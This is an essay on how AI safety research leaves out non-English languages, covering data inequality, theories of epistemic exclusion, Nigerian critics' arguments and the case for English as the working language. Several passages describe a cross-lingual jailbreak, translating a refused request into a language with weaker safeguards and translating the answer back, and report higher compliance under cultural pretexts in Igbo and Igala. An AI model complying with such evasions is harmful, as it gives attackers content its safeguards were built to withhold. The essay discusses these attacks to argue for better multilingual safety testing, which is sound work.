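# The exclusion of non-dominant languages from AI safety research and what it costs

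## What epistemic exclusion means and where language enters AI safety work

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through deliberate misuse or because a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Most of these researchers write in English, and they mostly train and test models in English too. Critics call the result epistemic exclusion, which means keeping people, or what they know, out of the making of knowledge, whether or not anyone intends it. They argue that the field leaves out speakers of other languages as researchers, as people its safeguards should protect, and as sources of information about what can go wrong. Others reply that a young field does best with a single working language. A third group would prefer that other language communities build their own safety research.

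AI safety research has no sharp boundaries. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of published studies, covers papers mainly about the safety of large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots), their robustness against deliberate attack, the detection of toxic text, or content moderation. In common usage, AI safety also includes government policy on AI.

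### The points at which someone chooses a language

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The model picks up many languages at this stage, including some the developer never set out to cover, because supposedly English web text contains stretches of other languages. The developer then trains the model on much smaller sets of example instructions and answers. These are almost entirely in English, according to *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the AI company Cohere's research laboratory.

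Safety training happens at this later stage. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for answers that human raters prefer, until it declines such requests and otherwise behaves as intended. A team that writes all these examples in English relies on cross-lingual transfer, in which behaviour learned in one language carries over to another. Where transfer is incomplete, a model may comply in one language with a request it would refuse in English. It may also over-refuse, meaning that it refuses harmless requests. Many developers add separate filters to screen the model's inputs and outputs, and these filters also have to be trained on text in some language. "Safeguard" is the general term for all these measures.

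Testing also involves choices about language. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare how safely different models behave. Red-teaming is less scripted. People or programs probe a model to find harmful behaviour before others do, and human red-teamers can only probe in languages they know. Translating an English benchmark extends it to more languages but does not localise it, which would mean adapting it to local facts, norms and usage. For example, a prompt about evading an American background check for gun buyers still describes an American offence when it is translated perfectly into Indonesian.

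Because human scoring is slow and expensive, researchers often use another language model, called a model judge, to score the answers. Peppin and colleagues argue that these judges are probably less reliable in languages with little data, so a team may be unable to tell whether its model has become any safer in them. The same weakness can carry over into new models, because developers increasingly train them on text written by older models, which write best in the languages they already handle well. Models also process text in fragments called tokens, and ChatGPT needs more of them to encode the same content in scripts with fewer digital resources, which makes each use, and presumably each test, more expensive.

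Users may write to a model in languages its developer did not plan for. Few developers list the languages a model supports. The French company Mistral claims to support only a handful, yet Peppin and colleagues report that multilingual users rely heavily on its models, more than on some models designed to be multilingual.

The other choices concern the language in which researchers read papers, take courses, apply for funding and answer reviewers. Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, lists linguistic barriers among the obstacles to taking part in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language and produces much of the safety work on chatbots. Most of these choices are easy to defend individually. For example, an engineer who writes a benchmark in English can reuse existing prompts and compare the results with earlier ones.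 Together, such choices can make the whole chain run in English without anyone deciding that it should.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

Much of the pull towards English comes from the availability of data. A high-resource language has a lot of digital text and labelled data for training and testing models, while a low-resource language has little. Labelled data are texts to which people have added the answer a program should learn, such as a translation. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) replaced this two-way division with six classes, measuring unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages in a language and labelled data by the number of entries in two large catalogues of language datasets.

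| Class | Name | Data | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Much text, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
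| 4 | Underdogs | Very much text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Vietnamese, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Winners | Very much of both | English, Japanese, French | 7 | 2.5 billion |

About 88 per cent of the languages fell into the bottom class. The number of speakers was a poor predictor of a language's class. For example, Dutch had about 29 million native speakers and Somali had 18 million, but Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles to Somali's 5,500, and 69 catalogued datasets to Somali's 2.

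Joshi and colleagues also examined how this limits the range of grammar in the data that models are trained on. Using a database that sorts languages by structural features, such as the order of verb and object, they counted the categories that occur in classes 0 to 2 but not in classes 3 to 5. They found 549 out of 1,139. A method that works on all the well-supported languages may therefore be untested on nearly half of the documented categories, which weakens any claim that it works for every language.

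The classification predates ChatGPT, and many languages have gained data since, so its placement of any one language is now historical. The mismatch with speaker numbers has lasted. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets. Among languages with at least one model, speaker numbers accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in the number of models (on logarithmic scales). The fitted line implies that a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. Nigerian Pidgin, with some 85 million speakers, had ten models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Latin and Ancient Greek also had more models than their speaker numbers would predict.

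Occhini and colleagues acknowledge that a model's presence on the site shows only that someone worked on the language, and the model may work badly. The count is still useful here because it shows where effort has gone. They link the strong position of Finnish and the Saami languages to the European Union's support for minority languages, which suggests that a language's resources depend heavily on which institutions have supported it.

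A non-dominant language has little presence in a particular field's research, data and institutions, however many people speak it and however much text it has. It need not be low-resource. Japanese is in the top class of the table but can still be non-dominant in a field whose researchers publish and test in English.

### What philosophers mean by epistemic exclusion

Whether this kind of absence wrongs anyone depends on which account of epistemic exclusion one adopts. The accounts differ on whether exclusion requires prejudice and whether it must be unjustified.

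In *Testimonial Injustice*, a chapter of *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker analysed cases in which a hearer's prejudice leads the hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. The main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where an all-white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts a Black man, Tom Robinson, despite plain evidence of his innocence. On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty, so testimonial injustice does not require intent. It does require prejudice, which is missing when Fricker imagines a philosopher who looks up a new acquaintance online, finds him listed under medical sciences and discounts his opinion on a question of ethics, not knowing he is an ethicist. That is an innocent error, and even if the search had been hopelessly careless, Fricker would call it a stupid mistake rather than an injustice.

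Fricker also observes that a speaker's accent can raise or lower their credibility with a hearer, especially in a single encounter. Her account applies easily to written English. A reviewer who honestly cannot understand a sentence does the writer no testimonial injustice, but one who takes unidiomatic prose as a sign of low intelligence does.

Fricker's other category, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when people cannot make sense of an important part of their own experience, or cannot convey it, because the common stock of concepts has a gap there. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it had no accepted way to say what was happening to them. This kind of injustice involves no prejudiced hearer, and Fricker calls it "purely structural", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* explains as meaning that no particular agent commits the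 wrong. A gap counts as hermeneutical injustice only if it comes from a structural prejudice that has kept a group from its share in shaping the common concepts.

The term "epistemic exclusion" comes mainly from the philosopher Kristie Dotson, who draws on an older tradition of Black feminist thought. In *A Cautionary Tale*, Dotson (2012) defined it as an infringement on people's epistemic agency that reduces their ability to take part in a community of knowers. Epistemic agency is the ability to use the community's shared words, concepts and standards persuasively to add to its knowledge and, where necessary, to revise those shared resources. Dotson added that an unwarranted infringement damages shared knowledge as well as the person. Critics of English-only safety research base much of their case on a similar claim, that exclusion harms the field and everyone who depends on its results.

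Dotson's later article, available in French as *Conceptualiser l'oppression épistémique* (Dotson, 2018), includes "unwarranted" in its definition of exclusion and reserves "epistemic oppression" for exclusion that persists. It also sorts exclusions by how much would have to change to end them. Some would end if people applied their existing standards fairly. Others require revising shared concepts, and the most stubborn require a community to recognise the limits of the whole framework it uses to judge. *Epistemic Injustice or Epistemic Oppression?* (Catala, 2024) connects this last kind with what Dotson calls contributory injustice, in which the excluded group has already developed the concept it needs but the dominant group declines to adopt it.

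The psychologist Isis Settles and colleagues, Dotson among them, brought the idea into the study of universities. In *Epistemic Exclusion* (2021), Settles, Jones and colleagues analysed interviews with 118 faculty of color at one predominantly white American research university. The interviewers asked about working life in general, not epistemic exclusion, yet 43 per cent of the faculty described experiencing it, according to a 2024 article by Settles, Jones and colleagues with the same main title. That article traces the devaluing of scholars to two biases that work together, a discipline's bias about which topics and methods count as rigorous and a bias about the competence of people from marginalized groups. One form of exclusion it lists is "comprehension exclusion", in which colleagues deny that a scholar's work is intelligible within the discipline.

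They say explicitly that once the biases are part of ordinary evaluation, exclusion can continue without any individual's ill will. They also say explicitly that some exclusion is warranted, as when well-placed judges find the work poor or clearly outside the field. This limits the interview evidence, because interviews record how scholars perceived their treatment and cannot by themselves establish that the rejected work deserved better.

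These studies dealt mainly with race and gender. Catala extends this work to language and argues that bias against non-native speakers and their accents pervades English-speaking academia. In one example, a Spanish-speaking academic's anglophone colleagues dismiss his work because of this bias, while people in Spain, where he lives, take him seriously. Catala does not call this oppression because he is excluded only within his profession, but he can still lose out on posts, funding and publications.

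Some absences fit none of these accounts well. The Aya project, run by Cohere's laboratory, recruited volunteers around the world to help build a model covering 101 languages. Peppin and colleagues report that the Burmese group began with 35 motivated volunteers and stopped contributing when civil war broke out in Myanmar. The Burmese data were missing even though no reviewer had underrated the volunteers and the organisers wanted their work.

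This too is epistemic exclusion in the broad sense that critics of AI safety research use, because that sense leaves open whether anyone is to blame and whether the exclusion is justified. Showing that safety research excludes most languages therefore doesn't show that it is wrong to do so. Someone who defends English as the common language can accept every figure about its dominance and still argue that the exclusion is justified.

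### People, languages and concepts

Writers on the subject often conflate three things that can occur separately. One is the exclusion of people as researchers. This exclusion can be partial, since a field may admit newcomers but confine them to a few topics. Tint argues that recent gains in diversity within NLP are concentrated in work on fairness and ethics and have largely not reached the field's core areas.

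Languages can also be missing as objects of study, when nobody tests or trains a model in them. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* shows how this differs from the exclusion of researchers. It surveys safety work on neglected languages and leaves out studies that deal with English alone, but it accepts only papers written in English. A study of Swahili prompts could therefore qualify if it were written in English, but not if it were written in Swahili.

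The last kind covers concepts and concerns that have no English form, such as a type of fraud, insult or threat that people in one place recognise at once but that no English list of harms includes. Dotson's contributory injustice is the closest match, because these people already have the concept and the field has not taken it up. English terms can also lack equivalents in other languages. A translator of a safety leaflet, for example, may find no Hausa word for the technical sense of "prompt".

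One of these exclusions can occur without the others. Suppose a native Yoruba speaker leads a safety team in London. She writes a paper describing a confidence trick that has a name in Yoruba but none in English, and her team writes fifty English prompts to test whether models will help with it. The field has admitted the researcher and taken up her concept, but her team hasn't tested the models in Yoruba and doesn't know how they would respond to a swindler in Lagos who used it.

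## The case that leaving languages out makes AI less safe

In a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hadiya Usman, who works for a childhood vaccination programme in northern Nigeria, described translating an AI safety leaflet into Hausa, which by her count has more than 60 million native speakers. The leaflet was meant for school walls, where a fourteen-year-old walking past should be able to understand it. To translate "deepfake", Usman had to write a whole sentence about a convincingly altered image or recording that shows someone doing or saying something they never did. She found no Hausa term, not even a borrowed one, for "prompt", meaning an instruction to an AI system. This made every idea that builds on the word harder to explain, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read.

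Usman concluded that if the language of AI safety doesn't exist in Hausa, the people she works with miss the protection as well as the discussion. She calls this "a safety argument", not a request for inclusion as a courtesy. She argues that the field is failing by its own standards because testers who work only in English can't catch failures that depend on how Hausa speakers express refusal, consent or trust. She makes the same case for Yoruba and Igbo, Nigeria's other two major languages. She also considers the problem urgent. Nigeria already has AI surveillance cameras in Plateau State, its central bank has made AI compulsory for real-time financial monitoring, and according to Usman none of the country's draft AI rules mentions Hausa.

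### The argument step by step

Usman doesn't number her steps, but her reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. People use AI models in many languages. (Empirical.)
2. Developers build and test safeguards in only a few of those languages. (Empirical.)
3. Some failures are specific to a language, and testers who don't use that language can't find them. (Empirical, and the most open to dispute.)
4. The blind spots are therefore systematic, and they fall on the people with the least say over how models are made. (Partly an inference and partly a further empirical claim.)

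Few people dispute that AI models are used in more languages than their safeguards cover. Peppin and colleagues point to the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, whose 16 signatory companies together operate in almost every country. Neither those commitments nor the other international safety efforts that Peppin and colleagues reviewed give prominence to safety across languages.

The claim about testers needs evidence that language-specific failures exist and that outsiders can't detect them. There is some evidence that they exist. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, reports that models complied substantially more often in Igbo and Igala when the request came with a cultural pretext, such as research for a historical novel. Testing such pretexts only in English would understate the problem. But an English-speaking team could have found this weakness by translating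 its own prompts, so the claim that outsiders can't detect these failures is too strong as a general claim. It is more plausible for harms that nobody on the team has heard of.

Testers who don't speak a language can also misread a model's answers. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, warns that a model may look safe only because it didn't understand the prompt. A tester who only counts harmful answers will record a pass, even though a Yoruba speaker would see that the answer is irrelevant. A later model with better Yoruba could understand the same request and comply.

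If the earlier steps hold, undetected failures will cluster in the untested languages. Speakers of those languages differ in their power to press complaints. Japanese speakers have a rich state and large companies to press theirs, while a Hausa-speaking farmer mostly doesn't. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) goes further for Africa, tracing harms such as bias and electoral interference partly to design processes that leave Africans out.

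Social media offers a partial precedent. According to a 2024 essay in TIME, about 90 per cent of Facebook's users lived outside the United States and Canada, but its moderators spent only 13 per cent of their hours on misinformation outside the United States. The essay also cites the platforms' failure to control hate speech in Myanmar and Ethiopia. The parallel is imperfect because a moderator who reads only English cannot assess posts in Burmese, while a model's safety training may carry over at least partly from one language to another.

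### Oladimeji on who is missing

Anthonio Oladimeji, who leads AI safety work in Nigeria, made a related argument in a March 2026 forum post called *The AI Safety Conversation Is Missing 1.4 Billion People*, a reference to Africa's population. He reports that people who hear about his work often seem unsure whether it is really AI safety. He argues that the safety of advanced AI will depend partly on the laws, regulators and trained officials in place when it arrives. Where these are weak, people could lose control over important decisions gradually, without any single dramatic failure. Oladimeji attends some of the international meetings that set AI standards, and he says African delegations there have little technical support and almost no exposure to safety research.

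He also asks whose values developers are training into their models, since most of the people who rate the models' answers are Western. Oladimeji builds mental-health language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, and finds that what models have learned about distress from Western data is often wrong for West Africa.

Much of Oladimeji's complaint has more to do with where people live than with what they speak. English is Nigeria's official language, and he wrote his post in it. If every Nigerian spoke English, the country would still have few safety researchers and little influence over the rules. Translating every benchmark into Hausa would not fix most of what he objects to. His post is therefore better evidence about who lacks a say than about failures in particular languages. In the comments, he accepted that African safety work exists but said the wider field doesn't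 see enough of it.

### How the gap could reach English speakers

Peppin and colleagues argue that weak safeguards in other languages undermine safety "for all users". Their evidence is mostly about people who use languages other than English, some of whom encounter harmful output without looking for it. For example, models fall back on gender stereotypes when translating into Bengali and Turkish. The argument extends to English speakers only if someone deliberately exploits the weak safeguards to misuse a model.

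An attacker whose request fails in English can use a translation program to submit it in a language where the safeguards are weaker, then translate the answer back. The attacker doesn't need to know that language, and the victim can live anywhere. A model's safeguards against determined misuse would then be only as strong as they are in the least protected language it understands well enough to be useful. This requirement limits the attack, because a model that handles a language badly is also likely to give bad instructions in it. Peppin and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, produced more harmful content in low-resource languages but also followed instructions less faithfully.

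The TIME essay also describes how a swindler who knows no English can now ask a model in his own language for a fluent English email, without the broken English that used to be a warning sign of fraud. The victim reads English, but a developer who tests only English requests won't see how the model responds to requests like this one.

English speakers may also benefit when developers work on harms specific to other places, if results from Cohere's laboratory hold generally. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) summarises experiments that distinguished "global" harms (recognised everywhere) from "local" ones (dependent on a particular culture or history). Training a model against local harms also made it better at avoiding global ones. The result is encouraging, but the data covered eight languages, including French, Russian and Arabic, and most of them have far more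 text than Hausa. It's still largely unclear whether the same would hold for the languages Usman has in mind.

### Whether a missing word means a missing concept

The leaflet is a memorable example but weaker evidence than it looks. In his 1959 essay *Linguistic Aspects*, the linguist Roman Jakobson argued that any language can express any thought, filling gaps in its vocabulary with loanwords, coinages, shifted meanings or paraphrase. When Chukchi, a language of north-eastern Siberia, acquired a written literature, a screw became a "rotating nail" and a watch a "hammering heart". Usman's sentence for "deepfake" is a paraphrase of this kind. English also had to fill such gaps, coining "deepfake" in the 2010s and giving the everyday word "prompt" a new technical meaning.

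Hausa also borrows some computing terms but not others. Yakasai and Mukoshy (2025), in *Exploring pragmatic implications of artificial intelligence on language, learning, and knowledge construction*, give the loanword *intanet* for "internet" but the Hausa word *sauke* for "download". Teachers were also explaining AI in Hausa well before the leaflet. ThisDay's *Kaduna State, Google Launch First Hausa-language AI Learning Series* (2024) describes beginners' videos aimed at women in northern Nigeria. The danger is familiar there too. The Nigerian newspaper Leadership reported on a deepfake of the Emir of Kano, a traditional ruler in a largely Hausa-speaking city, that appeared to show him attacking government policies.

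Usman would accept much of this. She says that the problem isn't Hausa and that the idea of a deepfake exists in every culture. Her better reply is that somebody has to do the work of agreeing on terms. *Google Launches AI Glossary for African Languages* (Ndichu, 2025) describes how Google and its partners standardised 100 AI terms, including "deepfake", in Swahili, Afrikaans, isiXhosa and isiZulu, but not Hausa. Swahili alone took round-table discussions and a multi-day workshop with linguists, AI specialists and officials from across the region.

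The missing words show that an institution hasn't yet done a job for Hausa that it has done for Swahili. That is a problem on a poster, where a sentence can't replace a word. But how well a chatbot behaves in Hausa depends on its training, not on whether Hausa speakers have a word for what they type into it, so the missing words aren't evidence that it behaves worse.

### Whether exclusion from research means exclusion from protection

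Usman quickly infers that the safeguards don't protect people who are absent from the research. But research often protects people who had no part in it. Hardly any of the families in her vaccination programme helped develop vaccines, and the vaccines still protect their children.

Something similar can happen with language models. To teach its Aya 101 model to refuse harmful requests, Cohere's laboratory took harmful prompts that others had published, used another model to generate refusals, and machine-translated the material into 101 languages. According to *Translating Safety*, human experts judged that this cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78 to 89 per cent, although the general quality of the model's answers suffered. The training gave some protection to people most of whom had not written any of the prompts.

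Defenders of Usman's position can reasonably reply that translation only extends protection against harms someone has already listed. The same primer also warns that a translated prompt may lose its harmful intent or turn into nonsense, and a team with no speakers of the language may not notice. Usman has spent years building trust with 13 ministries and departments in Gombe State, and she credits that kind of trust with making health programmes work. Local people still have to get vaccines designed elsewhere to children, and they may similarly be needed to check that a safeguard works.

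Oladimeji goes further and calls it "architecturally compromised" to adjust a Western-trained model with local data, because the original training still shapes the whole model. He offers no measurements to support this. The Aya result counts against the idea that later adjustments achieve little, at least for refusing harmful requests, but that is much narrower than sharing a community's values.

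Protection can also come from outside AI safety. The journalist Alhassan Bala, for instance, founded Alkalanci, a Hausa fact-checking service that Leadership reports will check pictures and videos as well as written claims. Research on a language doesn't guarantee safety work on it. *HausaNLP* (Muhammad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) surveys a body of research on Hausa language technology, yet Usman says that one can find Hausa datasets but no Hausa red-teaming exercises. She overstates this a little, since *LSR* had included Hausa a few months earlier.

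People whose languages are left out of safety research may still be protected, but their protection depends on whether safeguards happen to carry over from English and whether outsiders correctly guess what could hurt them.

### The objection that existential risk crowds out local needs

Some African critics object to AI safety's priorities rather than to its language. Ashura Batungwanayo and Hayley Martin, students at two South African universities, wrote in 2023 about their experience of effective altruism, the movement whose forum Usman published on. They had joined because of its work on global health and found a heavy emphasis on existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They accept that AI safety matters, but they think its message doesn't relate to the problems Africans face every day, and that concentrating solely on existential risk could make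 poverty and education seem less urgent. When one reader disputed the implication that the movement had abandoned global health for stranger causes, the two students agreed that it covers a broad range.

A harsher version appeared in Daily Maverick (2022), a South African news site. It attacked longtermism, the view that we should give heavy weight to the interests of the vast number of people who may live in the future, as a doctrine that would eliminate existential risks even if that meant neglecting poverty and climate change.

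If these critics are right, bringing more Hausa speakers into AI safety could take capable people away from work their communities need more urgently. Usman takes this tension seriously but denies that her own case forces a choice between present and future harms. People in northern Nigeria are already using AI systems that lack Hausa safeguards, and rules written without Hausa speakers will also have gaps when the stakes are much higher. Her example is a biological attack carried out with the help of AI, where the response in northern Nigeria would depend on health workers and officials whom people trust and who speak to them in Hausa.

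Oladimeji's experience with Nigerian officials supports the same conclusion. He finds that talk of existential risk "lands poorly" with them, but they respond at once to the fear that AI will take Nigerian jobs and data and send the profits to San Francisco. He argues that officials who learn about misuse and failures of oversight because of that fear will also have more to contribute to international negotiations. The title of *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, by Abungu, Iradukunda and Cass-Beggs, shows that concern about advanced AI does not come only from the West.

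These answers show that some projects serve both aims, but funders still have to choose between projects. Usman's employer, New Incentives, is a top recommendation of GiveWell, which assesses charities by how much good they do per dollar, so a donor who funds Hausa red-teaming instead gives up a specific, well-tested way to support vaccination. Usman doesn't compare the two. But much of the money for Hausa red-teaming would probably come from AI safety budgets rather than vaccination budgets, and the work would then compete with other safety research, most of it in English.

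## The case for English as the working language

Nobody seems to have set out a full defence of English in AI safety, perhaps because the people who use it have rarely had to give one. This section draws the case from writing on the language of science, on how effective altruism should spread, and on what safety researchers should do first. The case consists of two pairs of arguments, and someone could accept either pair and reject the other. The need for a common language and the risk of mistranslation are reasons to write and explain safety research in English. The shortage of time and the steady improvement of models are reasons not to spend much effort on testing in other languages.

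### One language for a small field

A field that publishes in ten languages has 45 pairs of languages to translate between. If everyone in it learns to read and write one of the ten, nobody needs more than one extra language and no finding has to wait for a translator. A shared language matters most when a field is small. If only thirty people could spot a certain flaw in a benchmark, and they were spread evenly over ten languages, each paper would have just three competent readers. Newcomers also learn faster when they can read the whole literature.

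*Does Science Need a Global Language?* (Montgomery, 2013) makes the general case for a common language in science. Montgomery, a geologist who also writes about scientific translation, wants researchers everywhere to be able to read each other's work directly and "collaborate without mediators of any kind". In an interview excerpted in The Dish's *The Lingua Franca Of Science* (2013), he adds that a global language opens science to more of humanity. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs gives a political reason in *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World*, where he welcomes the spread of a common language because it makes it easier for people to organise across borders. Oladimeji's complaint about Africa's absence from AI safety is a small example, since writing in English let him put it directly to the people he was criticising.

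Van Parijs concedes that using English as the common language is unfair. Native English speakers get for nothing a language that others spend years learning, and their skill becomes more valuable as more people learn it. *Tackling the Anglophones’ free ride* (2007) proposes that each group should bear costs in proportion to its benefits, and calculates that fair subsidies for learning English would go disproportionately to the Chinese. *On the Permissibility of Free-Riding on the Global Lingua Franca* replies that free-riding is unfair only when people produce the shared good co-operatively, which learners of English don't. Van Parijs himself doesn't think the unfairness is a reason to give up the common language. His *Linguistic Injustice for the Sake of Greater Social Justice* (2020) argues that some linguistic injustice is necessary for pursuing social justice effectively.

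A harder objection is that researchers can't see what the field loses by working in English. In many countries scientists publish most of their work in their own language, and scientists elsewhere don't cite it. Montgomery says the value of this work may or may not be local, and "we can't tell". Scientific American's *Does English Have to Be the Dominant Language of Science?* likewise calls the benefits of a single language very clear and its drawbacks "more obscure". People who weigh the two will therefore tend to favour English, even if the drawbacks are greater.

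Defenders of English can answer that the remedy is to teach more people English. Montgomery recommends treating it as a core scientific skill, like mathematics, and cites the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Switzerland as examples. But Finland needed more than 25 years to put its program in place, including training the teachers, and he warns that without such investment many countries will draw their scientists only from a rich elite. This is slow for AI safety, where many people think they have only a few years.

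The argument is also limited to the language of papers and meetings. A paper in English can still report tests in Hausa, as *LSR* did. Even within that limit, the argument would fail if safety work in, say, Chinese or Japanese contained results that English-speaking researchers needed and rediscovered years later. Teams that worked through machine translation and caught errors as quickly as English-speaking teams would also undermine it.

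### Getting the ideas across accurately

Effective altruism supplied much of AI safety's early funding and staff, and its members have argued for years about how to take their ideas into other languages. The best-known case for patience is *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018), by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd had spent a year looking into effective altruism in China, and he thought most translation projects should probably wait.

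His main reason was "lock-in". Once the public has met one version of an idea, websites and articles keep that version in circulation, and first impressions are hard to change. Many people still believed that 80,000 Hours mainly recommended taking a well-paid job in order to donate, although it had repeatedly said that this usually wasn't the best choice. A hasty translation could entrench similar mistakes in a new language, where the movement would otherwise have had a fresh start.

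Todd's Chinese examples show how easily a translation can pick up unintended associations. The first Chinese name for effective altruism used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice. It also sounded foreign and like a political ideology, which the government might not welcome. One translation of "existential risk", *shengcun weiji*, differs by a single character from *shenghua weiji*, the Chinese title of a computer game. Existential risk is also a central term in AI safety, so this example applies directly there.

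Todd recommended starting with conversations among a few people who knew both the ideas and the local culture. Once a group had about 100 members, it could begin to write materials and test them on people it already knew. It would publish only after a lot of testing, and preferably books and podcasts rather than short articles. Todd wanted these groups to write new material for their own readers. A Chinese author might quote Mozi, who wrote around 400 BC about concern for all people, instead of the contemporary philosopher Peter Singer. The more distant the language, culture and politics, the longer Todd would wait. He thought French was relatively safe and Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic were the least safe.

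In the comments, David Moss objected that most of this was an argument against mass publicity rather than translation. He knew organisers who wanted texts in their own language for small groups, which would otherwise struggle with the English or do without. He added that a group's own version might differ more from the original than a translation would. Todd conceded that he had somewhat conflated the two, but said that in practice people who translate materials also publish them widely.

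Experience in other countries didn't settle the matter. A commenter from the movement's German-speaking branch strongly agreed with Todd. Two introductory books had come out in German, and journalists there kept returning to charitable donations and to Singer's views on infanticide. This looks like lock-in, but the same commenter said that much of the more advanced material existed only in English, so German readers may have seen only the simple version partly because nobody had translated the rest.

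A Czech organiser replied that his group had succeeded and might have lost its core members if it had waited longer. He also described obstacles to building connections in English. On his academic salary alone, a conference in Oxford would have cost him more than a month's disposable income, and he thought people unconsciously took polished English as a sign of intelligence. He expected some new groups to improve on the ideas and send the improvements back. Todd answered that the core of the Czech group already had experience with English-language materials and the wider movement, so it had followed his advice to some extent.

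Todd later softened his position, writing in a comment that he might have been too negative about smaller, culturally closer countries and that he wished he had stressed how important it is to expand into new languages. He still thought it was best to build a capable native-language team first and then invest heavily in it, and he praised the Tianxia Fellowship in China as an example.

On this reading, the fidelity argument counts against someone in San Francisco who machine-translates a safety leaflet and has it printed, but not against Usman, who already has the language and local connections that Todd asks for. It also gives no reason to avoid testing models in other languages, since a badly designed Hausa red-teaming exercise doesn't leave the public with a false impression.

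Both sides rely on anecdotes. A better test would compare countries that translated early with similar countries that waited, and ask newcomers in each how they understood the ideas. If the two groups understood them equally well, lock-in would matter much less than Todd feared. Waiting protects a message only while nobody else is spreading a worse one. Nigerian newspapers, for instance, will report on deepfakes without an agreed vocabulary.

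### Scarce time and the gravest risks

Many safety researchers worry most about a highly capable model that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, or that gives someone the means to do enormous harm. Such a model's goals and capabilities presumably depend little on whether its users write in English or Yoruba. If so, a month of work on detecting deception may improve safety more than a month on getting models to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba.

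It is hard to find researchers who say this about languages in particular. The closest published principle is in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which advises the field to concentrate on flaws that will persist in future models and "deemphasize issues likely to be resolved through model scaling", meaning training with more computing power. *Safetywashing* is about safety research in general, but poor performance in a neglected language is a natural candidate for the issues that scaling would resolve.

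Forecasts published in November 2026 suggest that much less time remains. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with most of the acceleration probably due to AI itself. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they roughly mean that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its automated ones with the best humans in the world working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and they say companies are not on track to align such systems. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No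 Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months.

Suppose a team plans to recruit native speakers of twenty languages, write localised prompts and publish a benchmark in 2028. If these forecasts are right, the results may arrive after the decisions they were meant to inform. But the same reasoning counts against slow projects in English. It would favour a two-week test of a new model in twenty languages over a five-year programme of theory.

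Researchers also have different skills. A Yoruba linguist who could judge a model's refusals next month probably couldn't study deception in neural networks instead, so hiring her takes little away from that work. Defenders of the priority argument can fairly reply that she still needs a salary and a manager, and that developers will fix only a limited number of the problems researchers report. Their argument is strongest where safety work is limited mainly by funding, management or developers' capacity to fix problems.

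The forecasts are also a reason to do some work in other languages. Lifland and colleagues would like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and they warn that China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher. Negotiating such an agreement would be much easier if Chinese officials and scientists could read the case for it in carefully written Chinese. A short deadline therefore doesn't automatically favour English, although this argument supports little work in Hausa and favours policy work over benchmarks.

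The argument would fail if tests in other languages revealed severe dangers that English tests had missed, because language coverage would then be one of the priorities. Its appeal to urgency would fail if human researchers were still indispensable in 2028, although its claim that some risks are far more serious than others would still stand.

### Whether better models will close the gap

There is good evidence that newer models handle neglected languages better. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had models translate English texts into 29 other languages and back again, and three model judges compared the results with the originals. A model's translation quality in a language had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of that language's share of the web. But the disadvantage for low-resource languages has shrunk with successive releases. Average scores in them rose from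 0.33 to 0.51, and the best recent models reached about 0.74.

In some respects, the leading models now perform better in other languages than in English. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collected over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and translated each into English. All four commercial models tested did better overall in the original languages. GPT-5.5 answered 77.5 per cent of questions correctly in the original languages and 71.3 per cent in English.

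Some of the gap that earlier studies measured between English and other languages may not have been real. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a task that leading models solve almost perfectly in English. GPT-5's performance fell by 17.6 per cent on the French version, and some models lost more in French than in Swahili or Telugu. Translation errors in the test questions and details of the scoring can explain these results, but a lack of French training data can't.

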